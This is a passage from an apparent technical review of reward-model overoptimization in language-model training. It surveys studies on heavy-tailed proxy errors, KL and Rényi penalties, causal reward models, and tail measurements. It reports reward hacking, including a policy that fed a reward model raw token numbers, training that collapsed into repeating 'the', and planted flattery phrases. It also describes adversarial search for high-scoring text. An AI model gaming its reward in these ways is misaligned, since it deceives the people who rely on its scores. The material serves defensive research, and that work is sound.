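But a target that rises and then falls doesn't prove an extremal failure, because heavy-tailed noise, or an error whose spread depends on the target, can produce the same pattern. A decline in the gold score would rule out independent noise only if the score fell below its starting value. Gao and colleagues say only that they expect extremal failures to be the main cause.

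Gao and colleagues' example of answer length shows that the curve alone can't identify the kind of failure. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. If length helps only up to a point, the failure is extremal. If longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, the failure is causal, and in these experiments it would look like regressional loss. In both cases, the gold score falls only if the extra length also does harm. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, but they use length here only as an illustration. A researcher could test it directly by changing only an answer's length, scoring each version with the gold model, and checking whether added length helps in the ordinary range but hurts at the extremes.

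Larger proxies did better, and the pattern is at least consistent with the extremal reading. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The optimized model's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

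### Early stopping and fresh labels

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score about the same. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

New labels could change the curve itself. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

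d(α − β log d + β log k).

Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind this estimate but did not test it. They note that fresh labels would not change any loss captured by α, which makes sense if α reflects noise and β reflects extrapolation.

The amount of training data also matters. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance and that more data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold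 gain that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M).

Their explanation treats gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of these might suit a given prompt. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than find the best of those answers, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Together with the KL limit K, this gives

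gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Allowing more divergence therefore stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant answers. More data also helps only slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), but a formula with log M fit nearly as well (0.990), and the data couldn't distinguish between them. For the larger proxies, the square-root formula fit significantly better. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not train any language models against their proxies. Their largest n corresponds to only 8 nats, so a good proxy's true peak may lie outside the tested range.

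### The gold model's own errors

A gold model's scores may not match people's preferences. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy was used to select the best of 10 draws, the result was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the selected answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was about potholes and scored 0.55, the highest gold score of the three.

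Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that different reward models tend to be correlated. If a proxy and its gold model share a mistake, optimizing for that mistake raises the gold score, so it looks like progress.

This limit affects an otherwise striking result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The proxies were language models that judged which of two stories was better, some after writing out their reasoning and others directly. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the direct judges did at every size. Yet when the judges were used to train story-writing models,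 the direct judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

The same reversal appeared within a single judge's training. An intermediate version of one reasoning judge had 79.2% accuracy but trained a better writer than the final version, which had 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary stories was therefore a poor guide to how a judge would perform once the writer had changed. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference between them.

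Cutting the regularization weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 380 to 1,122. This is consistent with the early-stopping result, because a strong penalty can stop a model either before or after it reaches its peak.

Raychev and colleagues then checked the direct judges' advantage with a different model, which picked stories by writers trained with direct judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold model was a direct judge from the same model family as the proxies, so its ratings may have been biased toward writers trained with similar judges. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated writer's stories began with the same line.

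Answers to math problems can be checked without relying on a model's judgment. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and measured accuracy. Accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, so the pattern isn't just an artifact of gold models. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of problem with a language model as the judge. The true reward collapsed during training even though the judge had access to the correct answers.

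Ackermann and colleagues argue that such failures often come from sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. They add a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which steers the model towards flatter regions. This prevented the collapse and did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. But their argument doesn't cover regions where the proxy is flat and wrong. Looking for sharp peaks wouldn't reveal the problem with the academy's straight-line proxy, for instance, which is less steep than parts of the violinist's true curve.

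### Tails thickened by hand

Researchers can also alter the proxy deliberately to learn more about the cause of a failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tests whether a Rényi penalty, which counts large increases in probability more heavily than a KL penalty does, protects the target when the proxy has a heavy tail. The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, against a proxy with 0.5 billion. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

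The proxy's scores looked light-tailed to begin with, so the researchers put the heavy tails in by hand. They replaced each score r with

sign(r) · |r|^κ,

where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, while 0.5 shrinks to 0.004. A few extreme answers can then dominate training.

With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and leveled off. The paper presents these results as curves and does not quantify the collapse. It does quantify the thickened tail, but with a statistic that gives most weight to very low scores, whereas optimization favors high ones.

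The transformation preserves the order of the answers, so it adds no ranking errors, and best-of-n would pick the same answers at every κ. It changes how strongly training favors the answers that the proxy already ranked highest, and it removes most of the score differences among ordinary answers. This is a narrower test than one in which the proxy mistakenly gives bad answers huge scores.

Using the same penalty weight in every run also weakens the comparison between penalties. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the penalty on any given model is at least as large at order 10 as under KL. Some of the stability may therefore come from stopping earlier. To separate this effect from that of the divergence's order, the researchers would have to tune the KL weight as well.

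The gold score came from a separately trained reward model. The proxy was trained on different preference data, which may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

Two further experiments have mixed value. In one, the researchers added heavy-tailed random noise to the proxy and again found stable gold scores with Rényi penalties, but they describe no KL run for comparison. In the other, large scores arose without any transformation. A model learned to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it raw token numbers. The two models translate these numbers into different text, so the reward model could give nonsense a high score. With a KL penalty, the score from a third model rose and then fell, while with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 it leveled off. The researchers did not add the heavy tail themselves in this experiment, but the setting is still artificial because the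 reward model was not given the prompt.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Where a proxy's errors fall in the reward range can matter more than how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by placing errors in different parts of the range and calculating their effects from a formula, without using trained models.

Let an answer's gold reward be the share of the original model's answers that it beats, so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. The proxy rearranges these values without changing their overall distribution. Write g(u) for the gold reward of answers with proxy score u. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimized model's average gold reward is

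∫ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average is also the win rate against the original model. The KL divergence depends only on β, so every such proxy uses the same amount of it. As β gets smaller, the exponential factor puts nearly all the weight on the highest proxy scores.

The table compares a correct proxy with two faulty ones. One reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, and the other reverses the order of the best half.

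| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Both faulty proxies have a correlation of 0.75 with the gold reward under the original model, so a designer who checked only the correlation could not tell which one would fail. The damage is smaller, though, when the proxy misranks a smaller share of the top outputs. If it reverses the order of only the best 10%, the win rate still approaches 0.9.

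The formula supports the claim that accuracy matters among answers with high proxy scores, which differs slightly from Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that what matters is accuracy among high-reward answers. In their examples, bad answers with wrong scores still score near the bottom. But suppose a proxy swaps the scores of the worst 1% and the best 1% of answers. Its correlation with the gold reward is still 0.88, yet best-of-100 picks one of the worst answers about 63% of the time. A designer who checked the proxy only on excellent answers could miss that the worst answers get high scores.

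Zhang and colleagues also trained models, using rubrics as proxies. GPT-4.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model used them to grade answers. GPT-4.1 then refined the rubrics by identifying differences between pairs of answers, either two "good" ones from a weaker model or two "great" ones from stronger models. GPT-4.1 was also the gold judge. The table gives each rubric's accuracy, meaning how often it agreed with that judge on pairs of stronger and weaker answers, and the trained model's win rates against a fixed opponent. Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

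| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers | Wins, general | Wins, health | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

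In the most informative comparison, one great pair made the rubric more accurate on stronger answers than one good pair did, but less accurate on weaker ones, and the model trained with it did better in all three areas. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the initial rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with four diverse pairs kept their gains for much longer. Scores on separate professional benchmarks showed the same pattern, so GPT-4.1's double role as rubric writer and judge doesn't fully explain it.

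Accuracy on stronger answers doesn't fully explain the results either. Diverse pairs gave slightly lower accuracy than the other four great pairs, yet the resulting models won more often in every area. More varied answers may have exposed faults that were absent from the accuracy test, which used answers from only two models.

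## Experiments on reward models built to use only causal features

A rubric lists features that should make an answer good, so grading by rubric nearly follows the advice to reward causes. Other researchers have trained reward models to respond only to such features and to ignore length, style and flattery. If overoptimization came only from non-causal features, optimizing against a reward model that really ignored them should never lower the target.

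### Causal rubrics and rewritten answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome. They assume that a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, fully determine how well an answer serves a question. Everything else about the answer, such as its length, is spurious, even if it predicts people's preferences. Crome doesn't need a list of the spurious attributes. It works in four steps:

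1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with sample answers and lists five causal attributes.
2. The same model rewrites answers along one attribute at a time. It improves answers that people rejected and degrades answers that they preferred. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version that is better on that attribute counts as the winner.
3. Rewriting can change spurious attributes too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. The researchers therefore attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Both answers are useless there, so the reward model has to learn not to prefer the longer or neater one.
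4. The researchers discard synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets clearly right, and train on the rest together with the original comparisons.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training loss for a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

where σ(Δ) is the predicted probability that the first answer beats the second.

This is lowest when the scores are equal.

In one example from the paper, a user asks for a table showing two causes of global warming. A language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as causal attributes. Format makes sense here because the user wants a table, but elsewhere Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as a typical spurious attribute. Whether a feature is causal can therefore depend on the question, and Crome leaves that decision to the language model.

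The original training set had about 60,000 comparisons, and the rewrites made it about 3.5 times as large. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, Crome beat RRM by 5.3 percentage points with Gemma-2-9B as the base model (87.8% against 82.5%), by 4.5 points with Gemma-2-2B and by 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are for the version that compares two answers directly.

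A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the same pairs in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 72.7%, RRM 64.7% and the ordinary model 60.0%. On held-out comparisons from the original data, Crome was slightly worse than both. One would expect this from a model that has stopped using cues that predict the labels without making answers better.

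### Other ways to remove spurious features

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model's structure instead of its data. Their CausalRM splits the network's summary of an answer into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Only the causal part affects the score. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training pushes the network to make those estimates inaccurate.

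This procedure sorts information by whether it predicts preferences, not by whether it makes answers good. If flattering answers often win comparisons, flattery predicts preferences, and nothing in the second predictor's task keeps it out of the causal part. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may help. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general.

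CausalRM still did well in tests of known biases. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data that also contained the phrase, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. CausalRM's average score hardly changed with the length of a math solution, while the ordinary model tended to give long solutions lower scores.

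The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B for math and Qwen2.5-7B for dialogue. On unfamiliar test sets, CausalRM was 2.6 points more accurate than the best competing reward model in math and 1.6 points more accurate in dialogue. Language models trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of math problems of familiar kinds, compared with 67.8% for those trained against the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for those trained against the best competitor.

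The method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires the designer to name the spurious feature. It sorts answers into groups by that feature, such as short and long answers, and penalizes the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. All the experiments used Llama-3 8B.

To test for flattery, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. After training against an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, or to 19.8% when they applied it separately to preferred and rejected answers. They also report that their method achieved a better trade-off between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The method roughly halved a measure of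 demographic discrimination, from 0.121 to 0.058.

Removing a correlation can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, the separate penalties cut the bias linked to mentions of music from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The single penalty raised accuracy to 88.4% but left a bias of 9.5.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct the scores of an existing reward model that grades each step of a math solution. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into separate features, and look for features whose activity differs between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They treat such a feature, Z, as a hidden influence on both the reasoning X and its score Y. The correction is Pearl's backdoor formula,

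E[Y | do(X)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

The researchers set the feature to each of its usual values in turn, score the step each time, and average the scores, weighting each by how common that value is. The feature's actual value no longer affects the final score.

Song and colleagues tested two reward models with three language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Correcting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the method finds features connected with the reward model's mistakes. But the experiment doesn't establish that those features are stylistic. In one example, the reward model gave a score of 0.827 to a step that wrongly called lines with slopes of 2 and −2 perpendicular, which could simply be because it handles geometry poorly.

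### Did the target still turn down?

All four methods improved on an ordinary reward model, at least on the biases they addressed. Whether they also prevent overoptimization depends on how the target behaves as optimization gets stronger.

| Study | Optimization tested | Target measured | Result as optimization increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Best-of-n, n up to 32 | Judged quality, safety, math accuracy | Harmful answers became more common |
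| Yang and colleagues | One pass of reinforcement learning | Math accuracy, judged quality | No downturn reported for CausalRM |
| Wang and colleagues | KL penalty weights from 0.003 to 0.1 | Win rate, plotted with answer length | No curve of target against KL |
| Song and colleagues | Search keeping 2 or 4 partial solutions | Math accuracy | Almost no change |

Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 draws. Srivastava and colleagues stopped at 32, but they argue that Crome's advantage as the number of draws grows shows robustness to rare spurious features, which tend to appear when there are many draws. A flaw found in only one answer out of 10,000 will seldom appear in 32 draws.

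The comparison of answer quality can't reveal a downturn either, because it is relative, and both models' answers could have been getting better or worse in absolute terms. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers selected by Crome beat those selected by the ordinary model in 28.1% of cases and lost in 13.9% at n = 4. At n = 32, they won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. There were fewer ties at the larger n, but Crome won about two thirds of the decided cases both times.

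The safety results do have an absolute scale. As n increased from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Crome prevented less than a quarter of the increase, though Srivastava and colleagues present the result as a success because Crome's rate was lower at every n and the gap widened. Stronger selection therefore made safety, one part of the target, worse even with a reward model trained to use causal attributes.

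This doesn't prove that a causal attribute was responsible. Refusals of harmless requests also became rarer, from 7.6% to 6.0% with Crome, so selection may have favored answers that did what the user asked. That is usually a real merit, but not when the request is harmful. Leftover spurious features could also be responsible, since Crome's accuracy was still about 15 points lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench.

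Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring how actual performance changes as a model is optimized against a reward model. Throughout training, they tracked the accuracy of final answers to math problems and the reward that each reward model predicted. Accuracy declined to varying degrees with the competing reward models, but kept moving together with predicted reward when CausalRM was used. This is good evidence that CausalRM delays at least some failures.

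However, the curves are plotted against training progress instead of KL divergence, so a reader can't tell whether the model trained with CausalRM moved as far from its starting point as the others did. The worst collapse, which occurred with a competing reward model called InfoRM, was also unusual because solutions often stopped before giving a final answer in the box that the accuracy check requires. This was a real failure, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model produces too much of something good.

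Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, which is part of what a test requires, but they did not report how the target changed with KL divergence. Song and colleagues doubled the number of partial solutions their search kept, but no accuracy figure changed by more than 0.6 points, with or without the correction, so there was no overoptimization in that range for the correction to prevent.

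### More of a good thing

A reward model could get a perfect result on tests for length, style and flattery and still have the violinist's problem. Her academy's proxy passes every test of this kind, because changing her clothes or manners would never change her score.

A reward model could fail in the same way with thoroughness. If adding relevant detail improves most answers in the training data, a model that doesn't reward length itself may still give a higher score for every further detail, including details that obscure the point the user needed. Thoroughness does improve quality in the ordinary range, so none of the methods would remove it.

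Crome's training data offer little protection against this. The method improves rejected answers and degrades preferred ones, so its rewrites don't include good answers that are deliberately overdone. Listing conciseness as a separate attribute, as in the global warming example, may help, but the reward model must still learn to weigh conciseness against completeness at levels of detail absent from its training data.

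The theory behind Crome excludes the problem by assumption. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, their rewrites let a model recover the true effects of causal attributes even among a very large number of spurious ones. Every attribute in that setting is either +1 or −1, so an answer can be thorough or not, but it can't be too thorough. The true reward may include products of two different attributes, but the square of any attribute is always 1, so no term can curve the reward as −0.5X² does in the violinist example. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are simplifications.

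CausalRM's theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't determine how the score should behave beyond the training data. Yang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the causal part is identifiable "up to an invertible transformation", so a method can find the right information but may stretch or compress its scale. The last step of CausalRM is linear in the 128 causal numbers, so the score has no peak as a function of those numbers, although the network that computes them from the text could still introduce one.

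### Is most reward hacking spurious?

It is reasonable for these methods to concentrate on spurious features. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking in language models often comes from correlations with length, flattery, particular concepts or demographic groups. More data of the same kind won't remove these correlations, because the new data contain them too. Long or flattering answers are also easy for a language model to produce, so an optimizer is likely to find them early.

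Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls reward hacking "precisely a manifestation of causal blindness". According to his theorem, a predictor that gives the true expected outcome for every value of the causal features does as well as possible in every environment. For the violinist, that predictor would be 6X − 0.5X², which never fails. But the theorem assumes the whole curve is known, and it can't be determined from the academy's records.

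Fokoué's proposed remedy has the same limitation. He suggests randomly assigning response templates that fix an answer's format independently of its content, and using them to estimate how quality affects preference without interference from surface features. The estimate is a single slope, calculated as a ratio of covariances. If the academy randomly assigned students between one and three hours of practice, the same method would give a slope of 4, the same slope as the proxy that failed.

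There is little evidence on how common each kind of failure is. In the two flattery experiments, the researchers planted the spurious phrase themselves, so the results show that their methods can remove such a feature but not how often one causes trouble elsewhere. Song and colleagues report that reward hacking appeared in 49.5% of their error cases, but they count any wrong step with a high score as reward hacking, whatever the reason for the score. Their labels also may not be fully reliable, since they describe one solution as containing a sign error when the solution they print is correct.

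Spurious features plausibly cause most of the failures people notice under moderate optimization, and removing them is worthwhile, but they may not be the only cause. Once they are gone, an optimizer has to raise the score through the remaining features, which could push those features further from their ordinary values than before.

A direct test would need a gold reward that peaks at a known value of a causal feature, such as one that adds a point for each relevant fact up to ten and subtracts a point for each fact after that. Researchers would train an ordinary and a causal reward model on answers with two to six facts and confirm that the causal one ignores length and style. They would then optimize against both while recording the gold reward and the KL divergence. If the gold reward fell because answers contained too many facts, spurious features could not explain the drop. The gold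 reward might not fall, because a large pretrained model may already have learned from other text that an answer can contain too much.

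## Measurements of existing reward models: how their extreme scores behave

In theory, a heavy-tailed error can make optimization fail where a light-tailed, independent error would not. How much this matters in practice depends on the reward models developers use. Some researchers have measured the distribution of these models' scores, which requires no knowledge of the target. Others have used tasks with checkable answers to test whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

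### How to measure a tail

A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values that a known distribution would give at the same ranks. If the scores follow that distribution, the points form a straight line. If that distribution is exponential, a lighter tail in the scores makes the plot flatten towards the top, and a heavy tail makes it keep getting steeper.

The Hill estimator reduces the tail to one number. With s₁ as the highest score, s₂ as the next highest and so on, it is

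H = (1/k) · Σ log(s_i / s_(k+1)), summed over the k highest scores.

If P(S > x) = 1/x^ν, then H is about 1/ν for any k, so a 1/x³ tail gives about 0.33. Researchers plot H against k and look for a range where H stays level.

The estimator is meant for heavy tails and, according to *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026), should do poorly on light ones. For exponential scores, the correct value is zero, but H averages about 0.18 over the top 1% and 0.13 over the top 0.1%. Adding a constant to every score also changes H, but doesn't change a reward model's predictions.

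Another method fits a curve to the scores above a high threshold. The chance that such a score exceeds the threshold by more than y is modeled as

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive and exponential if ξ is zero, and it has an upper limit if ξ is negative. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied this method to toxicity ratings of text from four language models and found that it easily produces false results. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The ratings were probabilities, which can't exceed 1 and so can't be heavy-tailed, yet the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.

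Sampling also rarely reaches extreme scores. A sample of 16,000 answers contains about 16 from the top 0.1% and probably none from the top millionth. Researchers can study rarer scores by searching for high-scoring text directly.

### Light tails in two reward models

Kwa and colleagues used quantile plots, the Hill estimator and a search to study two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, since one outlier suggested a possible heavy tail but the Hill plot was consistent with a light one.

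Random tokens don't resemble a language model's usual output, so they also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores for these texts were approximately normally distributed, and the Hill plot never leveled off. This result is more relevant than the one for random tokens because developers usually start from a model that writes sensible text.

The sample can't rule out every heavy tail, though. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is only 160 scores, so an estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.08. That is precise enough to distinguish a 1/x³ tail (ξ = 0.33) from an exponential one, but not a 1/x¹⁰ tail (ξ = 0.1). Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a curve of this kind or check whether their results were stable across thresholds.

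For the search, Kwa and colleagues used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. It repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, but the log-probability that Llama would write it was about −1,340. A model that produced this text 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence of

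0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The paper gives the gain in average score as 0.02571, but its formula, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals about 0.019. The formula probably has a sign error, since the printed gain would be correct if Llama's average score were −0.3329. Either way, the gain is tiny. Keeping only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts would use the same 13.35 nats and raise the average by nearly five standard deviations if the scores were normally distributed.

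The construction that defeats a KL penalty needs texts whose scores are enormous relative to how improbable the texts are, and this search found none that came close. But it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a stronger method would find a heavy tail.

They also showed that training can exploit a heavy tail if one exists and is easy to find. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a proxy score that was the sum of an ordinary reward model, which served as the target, and a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty to hold the divergence near a fixed value. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy score passed one billion.

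### What light tails imply about the errors

If reward models have light tails, errors that are independent of the target wouldn't explain the fall in gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on the target. They suggest that answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike, and that a reward model might be safe if its errors were unrelated to human preferences.

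This inference has gaps. Kwa and colleagues measured scores, not errors, although two heavy-tailed quantities would have to cancel almost exactly to give a light-tailed sum. Gao and colleagues also used different reward models, whose errors may have been heavy-tailed.

Dependence is still a plausible explanation, and it doesn't require a curve like the violinist's. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) covers the case where right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores and the right ones score higher on average. If the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, best-of-n improves at first but eventually fails, as it does with other normal errors of unequal spread.

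The score above which wrong answers become the majority depends heavily on the spread of the scores. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, they become the majority above a score that about one answer in 125 reaches. If it is 1.25, only about one answer in 90,000 reaches the corresponding score. Yet a right answer outscores a wrong one 71% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the two cases.

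### Checking the top-ranked answers

When answers can be checked, researchers can measure the failure itself without first estimating a tail. Gui and colleagues rank the answers to each prompt by score. Let Q(u) be the average correctness of answers at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes answers that beat 99% of the others. The expected correctness of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, integrated from 0 to 1.

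At n = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q(u) does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or moves in only one direction. It is therefore safe to stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps.

The main measure, tail excess, is the average correctness of the top-ranked answers minus the average correctness of all answers. If it is negative, the reward model's top-ranked answers are less correct on average than answers picked at random. Tail excess uses the scores only to rank the answers, so stretching or compressing the scores doesn't change it.

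The first simulations covered 162 combinations of three target distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and target. As n increased to 512, the target value of the best-of-n choice clearly peaked and then declined in 69 of them. With a uniform target, this decline appeared at every correlation for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but never for normal errors. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and made it begin at a larger n. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a target that ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7.

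In 12 further simulations, the errors were normally distributed, with a spread that depended on the target. When the spread was widest for the worst targets, best-of-n declined at four of the six correlations. In one of these cases, the proxy still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

The second set of experiments used real reward models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. With both the question and the answer as input, none of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline on either dataset.

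Gui and colleagues then removed the question. With Tulu-3 8B as the reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when they replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]", so the missing question alone doesn't seem to explain the drop. Removing the question entirely also made the answer appear as if the user had written it, which may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. A preference for longer answers can't explain the drop, because the top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to put a final answer in a box.

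### The failures in code generation

The largest test used PPE, a public collection of answers from four language models to five kinds of task: competition math, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, programming, and following instructions. Each prompt had 32 answers. Gui and colleagues calculated tail excess for all 65 pairings of thirteen reward models with the five tasks, using the top four answers to each prompt.

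Tail excess was negative in six pairings, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. Rank accuracy in the table is how often the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
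| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and fall, peaking at n = 2 and then losing 0.059 by n = 32. For the last four models in the table, a single random answer was better than any amount of selection. One of these four has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the problem.

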